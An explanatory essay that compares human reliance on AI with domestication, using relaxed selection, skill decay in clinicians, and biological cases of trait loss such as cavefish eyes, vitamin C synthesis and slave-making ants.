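# Relaxed selection and capacity loss in domestication as a comparison for human dependence on AI

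## What does it mean to compare AI dependence with domestication?

Domestication is heritable change in a population of animals or plants that lives and breeds under human management. Farmers feed and shelter their animals, drive off predators and often choose which ones mate. After enough generations, the animals differ from their wild relatives in body and behaviour, and many species also have smaller brains. Some writers expect a similar change in people who rely on artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems keep supplying work, answers or decisions that people would otherwise produce themselves ("AI provision"), people may lose the ability to produce them.

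By at least one recent definition, people can be domesticated only in a figurative sense. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) defines domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to surroundings that humans create. Under this definition, a population is domestic if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. The definition deliberately excludes people, because people make those surroundings and so cannot be more or less adapted to them. It therefore does not settle whether the comparison is a good one, which depends on whether the process that changed farm animals resembles the process that AI provision would start in people.

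### Four claims in a chain

The comparison rests on four claims, each leaning on the one before:

1. A provider meets a need that the members of a population used to meet for themselves.
2. Whatever kept up the ability to meet that need stops doing so.
3. The ability declines.
4. The population then depends on the provider.

In a simplified example, a shepherd keeps wolves away from a flock of sheep. A ewe that is slow to notice a wolf now raises as many lambs as an alert one, and over many generations the flock becomes less wary. If the shepherd leaves, the wolves eat the sheep. In a second example, an AI system reads a hospital's scans. The radiologists read far fewer scans unaided and get worse at spotting faint tumours. When the system fails one morning, the hospital has to close its clinic.

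In both cases, an ability declined once the thing that maintained it was gone. But there is an important difference in how the ability had been maintained. The sheep stayed wary because unwary sheep died, while the radiologists stayed sharp through practice.

Any step in the chain can also fail to lead to the next. A commuter who buys a car may still run at weekends for pleasure, and so keep the ability even though a machine now meets the need. Or an ability may decline without leaving anyone dependent, as with shoeing horses, which few people can do now but few need done because they don't own a horse.

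Dependence can even arise without any decline. Kohl (2025) uses house cats to argue this against Lord and colleagues in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*. House cats live only around people in Europe but thrive in the wild in Australia, where they found abundant prey and no competitors. The European cats' dependence may therefore reflect where they live rather than any lost ability. Kohl concludes that dependence alone is not domestication, which requires heritable change. Similarly, if a hospital cannot work without its AI system, its doctors have not necessarily got worse. The hospital may have taken on more patients than even good doctors could see without the system.

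### Butler's letter of 1863

The comparison is much older than AI. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, had signed it "Cellarius". He proposed that machines also descend from simpler ancestors, and that usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes animals. He argued that people were building their own successors and would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

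In Butler's account, machines will treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat their livestock, because they will need people to build, feed and repair them. To illustrate this dependence, he asks the reader to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except humans has died and all foreign trade has stopped. The loss of human life would be terrible, he argues, and machines without people would fare at least as badly.

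Butler's letter leaves out the middle of the chain, because he does not predict that people will lose abilities. He says that under the machines man will "continue to exist, nay even to improve", and will probably be better off than in his wild state. At the end he calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. This tests only whether people depend on machines, not whether they have lost abilities. A city that got its food by rail in 1863 could not have given up the steam engine, but its inhabitants may have walked, dug and calculated as well as their grandparents.

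Later writers have supplied the missing steps. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks suggests that human brains may evolve to be smaller as machines take over memory tasks, and that people will still do remarkable things "as long as they can access the AI".

Butler's remark about kindness raises a separate question, which is whether machines that need people would come to benefit them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems that share the same technology can all fail at once, and people then choose which to restore. Helpful behaviour can spread if people reliably restore the helpful systems and the systems cannot restore themselves. It can disappear if either condition stops holding. This result bears on how risky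 dependence would be once it existed, but not on whether people would lose abilities while becoming dependent. Discussing that loss requires some terms from evolutionary biology.

### Five terms

In natural selection, heritable traits become more common because their bearers leave more offspring. Brooks gives the example of early dogs. People chased away or killed the more reactive of the wolves that hung around them, which gradually made genes for skittishness and aggression rarer. Biologists call it relaxed selection when a source of selection that used to maintain a trait weakens or disappears.

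Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that comes from genetic differences. In a herd where every cow eats the same feed, genes account for a larger share of the variation in milk yield than in a herd where half the cows go hungry. Selection can change a trait in the next generation only to the extent that the trait is heritable.

In genetic drift, gene variants become more or less common because of luck in which organisms reproduce. If a storm kills most of the plants on an island and the few survivors all happen to have white flowers, the variant for red flowers is lost, even though it didn't harm the plants that had it.

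Plasticity is change that the environment causes in an individual's body, brain or behaviour without changing its genes. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of moose that grew up where people had wiped out the predators. These moose were less vigilant, but mothers that lost calves to returning wolves quickly became vigilant.

Cultural transmission is the passing on of knowledge and behaviour through learning. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) calls language perhaps the most pervasive example, since every child learns it from other people.

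### Three routes of decline

An ability can decline because a population's genes change, because individuals don't develop or practice it, or because one generation stops teaching it to the next. These causes differ in what is lost, how long the loss takes and what would restore it.

On the genetic route, a population loses the gene variants that helped to build the ability, over a number of generations. Mutations that damage the ability no longer reduce the number of offspring their bearers have, so they can accumulate. Drift may also remove useful variants by chance, and if the ability took a lot of resources to maintain, selection may favour individuals with less of it. Lahti and colleagues report that freshwater worms lost their resistance to cadmium, a toxic metal, within 9 to 18 generations of the clean-up of a polluted site, probably in part because non-resistant worms moved in. California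 ground squirrels in the Lake Tahoe basin, at the other extreme, have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, but they still recognise snakes and throw sand at them.

Human generations last a little under thirty years, so 9 to 18 of them would take roughly 250 to 500 years. This only converts generations into years and is not a forecast, since a worm's tolerance of cadmium and a person's capacity to reason have little in common. "Modern technology insulates us from selection in many ways," Lahti said in NESCent's *Study examines the evolutionary fate of 'useless' traits*, a 2009 announcement from the research centre that supported the work, and he called it valid to ask what the effects would be. Training might help individuals make the most of the ability they had, but it would not reverse a loss of this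 kind. The variants would return only if selection favoured the ability again and some variation remained for it to act on, or if the population interbred with another that had kept them.

When capacity is lost through development and practice, individual people perform worse but the genes don't change. This can happen within months. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports that the shortest interval at which researchers have found a decline in surgical skills is 11 weeks, in medical students performing the harder tasks of keyhole surgery, and that no single time frame fits all skills. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year.

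The decline is often partial. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners who returned after a year had kept about 76% of the speed they had gained in training and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the error estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 25% to 92%. They dropped the needle and thread more often than before, but made no more unnecessary punctures in the practice tube. These figures reflect disuse without AI, and most of the research is on novices or recent graduates. A surgeon with twenty years' experience may retain more skill.

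On this route, people may get worse at something they could once do (skill loss), or never learn it because AI did the work during the period when they would have learned it (failure to learn). The medical literature calls these "deskilling" and "never-skilling". Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that severe cases of either can look the same on a single test without AI, because in both cases the doctor cannot make the diagnosis. He predicts that retraining would tell them apart. People relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so a doctor who once had the skill should regain it faster than one who never had it would learn it. The prediction comes from general research on memory and still needs testing on doctors who use AI. Greengrass also argues that failure to learn can affect senior doctors as well as students. A senior doctor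 who meets an unfamiliar disease is a beginner with that disease, and will stay one if the AI system supplies the answer before the doctor has tried to work it out.

Practice restores a lost skill, and ordinary training supplies one that a person never learned, but some changes that occur during development are permanent. Lahti and colleagues give the example of ants, in which conditions during growth can leave some castes wingless for life. The workers' genes for wings are intact, and under other conditions the same genes produce a winged queen. If growing up with AI had similarly permanent effects on children (a possibility, not a finding), the remedy would be to raise later children differently.

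A whole population can lose a skill without any change in genes or brains if too few people learn it well enough to pass it on. This is called cultural loss. A language can disappear this way when parents stop speaking it to their children and the remaining speakers die. Later generations could have learned it perfectly well, but they have nobody to learn it from. The time this takes depends on how long the last skilled people live or work, so a trade that stopped training newcomers altogether could vanish in one working lifetime. While some of those people remain, apprenticeship will restore the skill. After they are gone, the population needs good records, outsiders who kept the skill, or the luck and effort to invent it again.

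One person's failure to learn a skill contributes to cultural loss but is not the same thing. One trainee who never learns to read a scan unaided is no threat to radiology if fifty others learn, but if none of them does, there will be no one to teach the next class. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali et al., 2025) similarly warns that AI may deprive trainees of difficult cases and, in the long run, produce a generation of clinicians less prepared to work without it. Skill loss among older doctors would make this worse, because they are the teachers.

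### Why evidence for one route is not evidence for another

The routes are easy to confuse because any of them can leave members of a population doing something less well than their predecessors did. Lahti and colleagues say that when an animal population has stopped showing some behaviour, the data are often too limited to tell whether the animals have evolved, responded to their surroundings, or both. A before-and-after comparison of human test scores has the same weakness.

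Telling the routes apart takes a different kind of study. One method is to raise animals from different populations in the same conditions. Researchers who did this with guppies from streams with many predators and streams with few found that plasticity accounted for most of the difference in some defensive behaviours. Another method is to restore the old conditions, as happened for the moose when wolves returned. With people, the nearest equivalents are to withdraw the AI system and see how fast performance recovers, and to check whether newcomers with a good teacher still reach the old standard.

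Without such a study, evidence of one kind of loss cannot establish another. Suppose radiologists get measurably worse after three months with an AI system. No new generation has been born in that time, so the result cannot show genetic change, and if a neighboring hospital still trains its junior radiologists without AI, it does not show cultural loss either. Similarly, the shrinking of a domestic animal's brain over thousands of years of breeding cannot be used to predict how soon a radiologist's skills will decline. The loss of a craft when its last master dies is not evidence about the genes of the people who might have learned it.

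It is doubtful that a quick loss of an ability through lack of practice is even a sign of a slow genetic loss to come. Lahti and colleagues observe that selection does not act directly on a trait that individuals have stopped expressing, unless keeping it in reserve reduces fitness. Such a trait can last longer in the genes than a fitness-reducing trait that every individual still expresses. They also observe that genetic differences can build up when they don't affect what individuals do, and some of those could damage the ability. So if people stopped using an ability as soon as AI took over the work, that might delay a genetic decline or hasten it, and we could not tell which from how quickly they got out of practice.

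## What happens to a trait once selection stops maintaining it?

Loss by the genetic route starts when a source of selection weakens, perhaps because a danger has gone away or because another organism now supplies what the trait used to provide (compensated trait loss). Lahti and colleagues argue that this change alone doesn't let us predict what will happen to the trait, because other sources of selection may still act on it. If hawks begin to hunt pale mice on dark soil, we can predict that the mice will get darker. If the hawks then leave, the mice might stay dark if dark fur helps them warm up in the morning, or get paler if it makes them overheat at noon.

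### What else acts on the trait

Many traits have more than one use, so a trait can persist after losing one of them. In tammar wallabies, the presence of even a single predator can maintain defensive behaviour. A trait that loses only some of its uses may also shrink without disappearing. One asexual bushcricket species no longer needs to hear mates, and its hearing organs have become smaller, with fewer receptor cells. But the insects can still hear, perhaps because hearing helps them avoid bats.

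Keeping a trait can also reduce the number of offspring an organism leaves. Lahti and colleagues call this a "constitutive cost" if it occurs in every environment. Some mosquitoes, for example, resist insecticide because they make an altered version of an enzyme that their nervous system needs. The insecticide can't disable the altered enzyme, but that enzyme works less well than the normal one. Resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller and are more likely to die in winter or be eaten by predators. Resistance still helps them leave more offspring while people are spraying, but selection begins to remove it once the spraying stops.

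Some traits hinder an organism only in certain environments. Legs served the ancestors of whales well on land, but probably became a hindrance as the animals spent more time swimming. The change that makes a trait useless can therefore also make it harmful.

A trait can reduce an organism's fitness even when it isn't used. This disadvantage may shrink over time, because mutations that offset it can spread. In a New England population of potato beetles, one of the disadvantages of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005. If this is common, a very old trait may reduce fitness less than a recent one.

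A useless trait can also survive through pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. If a gene helps to build both a useless trait and a useful one, selection removes mutations that damage the gene, which preserves both traits. Lahti and colleagues named this "buttressing pleiotropy". In 2009 nobody had shown it directly in a wild population, but they thought it likely for behaviour, because finding food, finding mates and avoiding predators use many of the same nerves and hormones. But if a mutation improves a useful trait and damages a useless one, selection for the useful trait will break down the useless one.

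Finally, a trait may have no remaining benefit and no disadvantage. Mutations then accumulate in its genes, and since a random change is more likely to damage a working structure than to improve it, the trait slowly decays. In the 1990s, biologists generally assumed that useless traits were lost in this way. By 2009, most studies that had looked for evidence that selection contributed to such losses had found it, although researchers may have looked mainly where they expected to find it.

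### Two worked cases

When keeping an unused gene is no disadvantage, mutation alone removes it slowly. Suppose that mutation breaks each intact copy with probability μ per generation, that nothing repairs it, and that broken copies do no harm. After t generations, the expected share of intact copies is (1 − μ)^t. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) gives a rate of about one in 100,000 for destructive mutations. At that rate, 99% of copies are still intact after 1,000 generations, and it takes about 69,000 generations for half to break.

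This is the rate for one gene, and a trait that depends on many genes has more places where mutation can cause damage. After about 690 generations, half of all sets of 100 such genes would contain at least one broken copy. Whether that matters depends on how much one broken gene impairs the trait. Trembling aspens give a rough idea of the combined effect. These trees can spread from their roots without pollen, and Lahti and colleagues cite a comparison of clones of different ages that implies a loss of sexual fitness of 0.01% to 0.1% per year.

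Now suppose that each intact copy of the gene leaves 1% fewer descendants than a broken one. The ratio of broken to intact copies then grows by about 1% every generation. For broken copies to go from 1% to 99% of the total, the ratio has to rise 9,801-fold, from 1:99 to 99:1. This takes 2 ln 99 / s generations, where s is the intact copy's disadvantage, or about 920 generations when s = 0.01. Mutation alone would have broken less than 1% of the copies in that time. If the disadvantage were 0.1%, the same rise would take about 9,200 generations.

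The second calculation leaves out the earliest stage, when a new mutation exists as a single copy and usually disappears by chance, even if it is beneficial. The full wait may therefore be longer.

Loss can also be much faster than this. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, a parasitic fly finds male field crickets by their song. Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein (2012), in *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress*, report that a mutation that removes the sound-producing structures from the wing went from near zero to 91% of males in 16 to 20 generations. Singing was still useful but had become dangerous, so this was more than relaxed selection. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, call it reversed selection when selection turns against a trait it used to favour, and they expect this to remove traits more reliably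 than uselessness alone.

### How cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra is a river fish that has colonised caves at least twice. The cave populations are blind and pale but can still breed with their sighted relatives, so researchers can study the genetics of these losses. Charles Darwin could not imagine how eyes might harm an animal living in the dark, so he attributed their loss "solely to disuse". Researchers have since identified two ways in which eyes might put a cave animal at a disadvantage.

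One reason an unused trait can be lost is the energy it takes to maintain. Nerve tissue uses a lot of energy, and direct measurements of metabolism show that a cavefish saves a substantial amount by not maintaining eyes and the brain tissue that serves them. Cavefish embryos still begin to form eyes, which then degenerate, so the saving probably doesn't come from never building them. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that cavefish from the Pachón cave also save 27% of their energy compared with surface fish by having no daily metabolic cycle.

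The other possible cost is a trade-off with senses such as taste. A gene called *sonic hedgehog* is more active in cavefish embryos, and raising its activity produces more taste buds and smaller eyes. Selection for a better sense of taste could therefore have reduced the eyes as a side effect. However, Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, bred hybrids of cave and surface fish and found that young hybrids with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark. This counts against the idea that the trade-off helps young fish catch prey, but it could still help adults or have some other benefit.

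Saving energy won't explain eye loss in every blind fish either. Some cave-dwelling electric fish in South America produce strong electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* argues that fish able to use this much energy must have enough food, and that their eyes probably decayed without selection for saving energy.

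Genome studies of the Mexican tetra have found signs of both processes. Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, searched the genomes of fish from seven cave populations and five surface populations for selective sweeps, the patterns a gene variant leaves when selection spreads it quickly. In an average cave population, about 14% of genes showed a sweep absent in related surface fish, including genes involved in eyes and pigment. The swept variants dated from about the time the fish entered the caves.

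*Population Genomics of Premature Termination Codons in Cavefish With Substantial Trait Loss* (Roback, Ferrufino and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at mutations that cut a gene's protein short. Between 7% and 30% of these mutations had reached a frequency of 80% or more in cave populations, compared with fewer than 2% in surface populations. In simulations, the genetic drift caused by a cave population's small size was enough to produce this difference without any selection for the broken genes, though a few of the real broken genes lay within selective sweeps.

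*A pangenome framework uncovers the role of deletions in repeated evolution* (2026) suggests that selection contributed to the losses. It identified 67 genes in which the two cave lineages had separately lost different stretches of DNA. Of these genes, 99% contained selective sweeps, compared with 8% to 15% of genes without such large changes. A deletion may have spread only because it was near a useful variant, but that coincidence in so many genes would be surprising.

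These results are compatible because the studies examined different mutations. Drift may have spread many of the small breaks while selection spread many of the large deletions. Culver and colleagues also conclude that both processes probably contributed to the loss of eyes and pigment.

How much neutral decay could have contributed depends on how long the fish have been underground, which is in dispute. Culver and colleagues cite an estimate of 161,000 to 191,000 generations, but also a study that puts the split as recently as 20,000 years ago. At the mutation rate used above, mutations would break 80% to 85% of the copies of a gene that had become useless over the longer period, but only 18% over 20,000 one-year generations. The date would matter less if the gene lowered fitness by 1%, since either period is long enough for selection to remove it. Culver and colleagues also report that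 blindness variants would need an advantage of about 1% to take over the caves while sighted fish kept arriving from the surface.

The length of a generation is uncertain too. Culver and colleagues repeat a calculation in which a broken gene has a 63% chance of replacing the working version by drift within 50,000 years. That figure requires generations of six months, which is roughly how fast the fish breed in laboratories. With the five-year generations stated in the calculation, the chance is about 10%.

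Neutral decay has gone on for much longer in some other species. According to *AlphaGalileo's Dark ages*, vision genes in the Ozark cavefish began to degenerate up to 11 million years ago, and researchers at Yale University use the accumulated damage to estimate the ages of caves.

### Armour, venom and the fear of snakes

Threespine sticklebacks that live in the sea have rows of bony plates that protect them from predatory fish. Many populations that settled in lakes with fewer predators have lost much of this armour. Sticklebacks that develop the plates grow more slowly in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water has fewer of the minerals needed to build them. Rayner and colleagues cite a lake population that died out after pike arrived, in part because it had lost its armour.

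The sticklebacks' behaviour changed much less. In tests, lake fish that had lived without large predators, in some cases for thousands of years, responded to a threat much as marine fish did. In a lake where trout had recently arrived, the responses seem to have grown stronger, so selection may have acted on the behaviour the fish had retained.

In ground squirrels, too, behaviour and physical traits have declined at different rates. After some 70,000 years without snakes, those near Lake Tahoe still recognise snakes but have lost most of their resistance to venom. Squirrels from some snake-free populations are even wary of sticks that look like snakes. The related Arctic ground squirrel, which has lived without snakes for an estimated 3 million years, inspects a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture and has no resistance to venom. So recognition seems to disappear eventually, but we can't tell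 from two species when that happens, or whether the loss is gradual or rapid.

Rayner and colleagues offer several reasons why behaviour might outlast body parts. A squirrel that never meets a snake uses no energy confronting one, so keeping the behaviour does it little harm. Differences in behaviour also tend to be less heritable than differences in anatomy, which slows any response to selection. And the behaviour may share nerve circuits with other behaviours the animal still needs. The silent crickets on Hawaii illustrate this last reason. Males without working sound structures have kept making the wing movements of song for at least 50 generations, although the movements use energy and produce no sound. The circuits that drive them probably also serve other behaviours, so a mutation that stopped the movements would disrupt those too.

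These explanations are plausible but mostly untested, because few studies have examined the genes behind leftover behaviours. No one has measured across many species whether behaviour lasts longer. An animal that still does something pointless is also easier to notice than one that has stopped.

A behaviour can also survive but become less effective. Village weaverbirds remove cuckoo eggs from their nests, and on islands without cuckoos they have kept the ability to recognise a foreign egg. But their own eggs have become less distinctive and less uniform, so they find it harder to tell which egg is foreign.

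### Captivity and refuges

Zoos and reserves come closer to domestication, because people have removed the danger. Rayner and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether animals there quickly lose their defences against predators and parasites. Père David's deer spent about 800 years in captivity, with few or no ticks, and still groom themselves in the pattern that removes ticks. However, all living Père David's deer descend from 18 animals, so selection may have had little genetic variation to act on. Impala, wildebeest and warthogs in parts of Africa where lions had been absent for up to about 20 generations reacted to recorded lion calls much as animals that lived with lions did.

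Other animals have lost their defences in a similar number of generations. A study cited by Rayner and colleagues reports that an endangered species lost antipredator behaviours within 13 generations of being moved to an island for its protection. About 50 generations after researchers moved some guppies to a stream with few predators, the males had become more colourful but the fish still schooled as before. In another guppy population, defensive behaviour had declined after about 100 generations.

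Conservationists need to know whether such losses are genetic. If animals only lack experience with predators, keepers can train them before release. If the genes have changed, training may not be enough. Rayner and colleagues suggest that exposing a population to a few real predators may then work better, because it restores some selection.

Feeding can also relax selection. When people supplied food to medium ground finches in the Galápagos, the birds kept their beaks and their ability to use them, but beak sizes became more varied. The population no longer fell into distinct large-beaked and small-beaked groups.

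### An ability that only one environment calls for

Plasticity can lead to a genetic loss that looks like an adaptation. Suppose a plant grows broad leaves in shade and narrow leaves in sun. Some of its seeds reach a deep forest, where their descendants only ever grow broad leaves. Selection there no longer removes mutations that damage the ability to grow narrow leaves, so these mutations accumulate. Eventually the forest plants grow broad leaves even in full sun. They grew broad leaves in the forest from the start and have only lost the ability to grow narrow ones, but a botanist might conclude that selection had favoured broad leaves there.

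Biologists call this mechanism plasticity–relaxation–mutation, after its three steps. *Bridging Tumorigenesis and Therapy Resistance With a Non-Darwinian and Non-Lamarckian Mechanism*, which applies it to cancer cells, describes it as largely overlooked. *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly* notes that researchers have rarely studied what happens to a seasonal ability when a species moves somewhere without seasons. The mechanism can remove a trait even if keeping it does not reduce fitness. It requires only mutation and time, so it should be about as slow as the first worked case.

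Water fleas have lost such an ability much faster. Many change how they respond to light when they smell fish, which helps them avoid being eaten. Researchers revived dormant water fleas from layers of lake sediment and found this response in six of ten clones from a period with many fish, but in only one of ten from about a decade after that period. Even with a new generation every week, mutation at the rate used above would have broken only about 0.5% of the copies of a gene in that time. Unless the difference is due to the small samples, it is more likely that the ability reduced survival or reproduction, or that existing variants without it became common.

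### Where general cognition falls

On this evidence, a trait should disappear quickly if it is a heavy burden on the organism and serves a single purpose, and persist if it is a light burden and shares its genes or nerves with something useful. The cavefish genes studied by Roback and colleagues fit the prediction about shared genes. Genes with protein-shortening mutations were active in fewer tissues than other genes, and they had more close relatives in the genome that might do similar work.

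The effect of relaxed selection on general cognition (the capacity to learn, remember and reason about many kinds of problem) is hard to predict. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection could favour having less of it once the benefits fall. But an animal uses its memory to find food, recognise rivals and raise young, so if one of these uses disappeared, the others would still maintain selection for memory. The first losses should therefore be in specialised parts of the brain. Cavefish, for instance, have a smaller optic tectum, which processes vision, than surface fish. By the same reasoning, a machine that took over navigation would do little to relax selection on human memory as a whole, because people would still need memory for almost everything else.

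This argument gives us more reason to think general cognition would not disappear than to think it would not shrink. The bushcrickets kept their hearing because it still had a use, but their hearing organs became smaller. If a provider took over enough of the tasks that made a large brain worth its energy, selection might favour a somewhat smaller one, even though every individual still had to think. Cognition also depends on many genes, so if it ever became useless, mutations in any of those genes could damage it.

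The framework does not predict how large such a reduction would be. Lahti and colleagues note that biologists have rarely had good enough measurements of how much fitness a trait takes away to test predictions about how fast it decays, even for traits as simple as armour. Most of the leftover behaviours that Rayner and colleagues review are also responses to particular things, such as a snake, a tick or a strange egg. Squirrels kept their fear of snakes for 70,000 years, but this is weak evidence about what would happen to a general capacity for solving problems.

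## What happens when another organism supplies what a trait used to provide?

If another organism supplies the function or resource that a trait used to provide, individuals can lose the trait and do just as well. Ellers, Kiers and colleagues (2012), in *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits*, named this compensated trait loss. The species' loss has to be genetic, so a plant that stops making a toxin only while no caterpillars are around hasn't lost the trait.

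An organism can also come to depend on a partner without losing any ability of its own. Some grasses, for example, have gained hot habitats where they can grow only because fungi living inside them help them withstand the heat.

### Why the loss is hard to see

A species with compensated trait loss looks healthy as long as it has its partner. For example, one fungus that causes blight in rice reproduces normally when certain bacteria live inside it. When researchers removed the bacteria, the fungus still grew threads but could no longer make spores, a dependence that nobody could have discovered by watching an untreated fungus.

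Ideally, biologists would have three kinds of evidence for a compensated loss: an experiment showing that the partner supplies the missing function, molecular work showing that the genes behind the trait have decayed or are no longer expressed, and a comparison with relatives that live without the partner, showing that the species' ancestors had the trait. Ellers and colleagues found only a few cases with all three. They also found few compensated losses in mammals and none in birds or fish, but biologists had sequenced few vertebrate genomes by then, so many losses may have gone unnoticed.

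### Vitamin C

Most animals make their own vitamin C, but humans, other apes and monkeys have to eat it. Fruit-bearing plants supplied so much of the vitamin that these primates could lose the ability to make it. *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* dates the failure of the gene needed to make it to about 61 million years ago in these primates and 14 million years ago in guinea pigs. Our genome still contains remnants of the gene, but seven of its twelve coding segments are missing. Lemurs and lorises have kept a working copy, according to the review *Vitamin C*.

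The dependence became obvious between the 15th and 18th centuries, when sailors on voyages without fresh fruit and vegetables developed scurvy. Training couldn't have helped them, because they all had the same broken gene. But any fruit that contained enough vitamin C would have met their need without restoring the gene.

Losing the ability to make vitamin C may have had an advantage, though biologists have generally thought the loss was neutral. *Loss of vitamin C biosynthesis protects from the pathology of a parasitic infection* (2025) reports experiments on mice infected with schistosomes, parasitic worms that need vitamin C from their host to produce eggs. Mice short of the vitamin suffered less disease and were less likely to spread the infection. Mice that could not make the vitamin but went without it only some of the time avoided death from both scurvy and the worms. These results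 suggest that a steady supply may sometimes permit a loss that selection then favours for an unrelated reason, though they don't show why our ancestors lost the gene.

### Partners inside the nest and inside the body

Leaf-cutter ants carry pieces of leaf to underground gardens, where they grow the fungus they eat. The fungus makes arginine, an amino acid (a building block of proteins), and the ants have lost the ability to make it themselves. Researchers found this loss in the genomes of two closely related genera of leaf-cutters, which may have inherited it from a common ancestor. The fungus depends on the ants too, because they protect it from disease.

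Bacteria called *Buchnera* live inside aphids and provide them with essential amino acids, while the aphids give the bacteria nutrients and a place to live. Both sides have lost genes. The aphid lacks several genes that *Buchnera* still has for making amino acids, and bacteria of this kind can have genomes a fifth to a tenth the size of those of free-living bacteria.

This shrinkage cannot all be attributed to what the host provides, because genetic drift can also spread gene losses, even harmful ones. Drift is strong in these bacteria because only a few pass from a mother insect to her young. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, cite an experiment in which researchers restarted populations of *Salmonella* from a single cell every day. The bacteria lost many genes, often to their disadvantage, although they had no host to compensate for the losses. Ellers and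 colleagues say that nobody has established how much of the reduction in insect bacteria is compensated loss.

### The wasps that had not lost their genes

Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, and the larvae eat the host. Adults of most species don't build up fat even when given unlimited sugar, which would fatten most other insects. In 2012 this looked like one of the best cases of compensated trait loss, supported by all three kinds of evidence. The larvae took so much fat from their hosts that the ability to make it had apparently become redundant.

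*Parasitic wasps do not lack lipogenesis* (Ruther, Prager and Pokorny, 2021) challenged this account, and some of its original proponents, including Ellers, have since revised it. In *Many parasitoids lack adult fat accumulation, despite fatty acid synthesis* (Visser, Le Lann and colleagues, 2023), they accept that several species make fatty acids, the raw material of fat, and that the genes for doing so are intact in the species examined. They also call their old term, "lack of lipogenesis", a poor choice. Even so, most adult parasitic wasps do not accumulate fat, and the reason is unknown.

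At least one species of parasitic wasp turns fat production on or off depending on how fat its host is. In *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, Visser, Alborn and colleagues (2021) raised daughters of the same mothers on either a lean species of fly or a fat one. They tracked labelled atoms from the wasps' food to see whether they ended up in newly made fat. Only the wasps from lean hosts made fat. To test whether this was due to the hosts' fat rather than their species, the researchers made the fatter species leaner with a low-sugar diet. Wasps from three of the four populations tested on these leaner flies also made fat. A wasp that makes no fat may therefore still be able to make it.

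### Ants that cannot feed themselves

Slave-making ants raid the nests of related species and carry off the young, which grow up to find food for the raiders, defend their nest and care for their brood.

The naturalist Pierre Huber tested how far one such species depended on its captives, in an experiment Charles Darwin describes in *On the Origin of Species* (reproduced by Darwin Online). Huber confined thirty of the slave-makers with their larvae and pupae and plenty of their favourite food, but no captives. They did nothing, and many starved. He then added one captive ant, which fed the survivors, tended the larvae and built some cells.

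Huber's experiment clearly shows dependence, but not how it arose. His ants had presumably lived with captives all their lives, so the experiment alone can't rule out that they could have developed the ability under other conditions. Genetic evidence from other slave-making species makes heritable loss more plausible.

*Convergent Loss of Chemoreceptors across Independent Origins of Slave-Making in Ants* (Jongepier, Séguret and colleagues, 2021) compared three slave-making ant species, each of which had evolved slave-making independently, with their three host species and two other relatives. It counted the genes for smell and taste receptors, which ants use to communicate and find food. The slave-makers had 308 to 315 smell receptor genes, compared with 403 to 421 in the other species, and 41 to 52 taste receptor genes, compared with 91 to 128.

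Relaxed selection could explain much of this, since an ant that never forages has less use for taste. But the smell receptor losses are harder to explain by disuse alone. Of 307 groups of related smell receptor genes, 18 had losses in all three slave-makers, compared with about five expected by chance. For taste, the number was 13 of 72 groups, close to the 10 or 11 expected by chance. Jongepier and colleagues suggest that some smell receptors had become harmful. For example, a receptor that helps an ant recognise strangers might make it reject the captured workers it needs.

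Selection on some of the slave-makers' remaining receptors is stronger than in their hosts, perhaps because the ants use these on raids. The size of the loss varies among ants that exploit other ants. *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species* examined three parasites of leaf-cutter ants. One had 263 smell receptor genes and its host had 467, but the other two had only 32 and 38 fewer than their hosts.

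### The Black Queen

Slave-makers take what they need by force, whereas many microbes use what their neighbours unavoidably release. Morris and colleagues named their explanation of the resulting losses the Black Queen hypothesis, after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts. Players try not to end up with this card, but somebody has to hold it. Similarly, a community may need some members to do a job even though each would grow faster if others did it.

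The hypothesis began with *Prochlorococcus*, a very common photosynthetic ocean bacterium. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and within hours there can be enough to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. In the ocean, other microbes break down the peroxide to protect themselves. Because peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, clearing it from their own cells also lowers its level in the water. This protects *Prochlorococcus*, which has lost the gene for a major protective enzyme. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that the microbes protecting it include its photosynthetic competitors.

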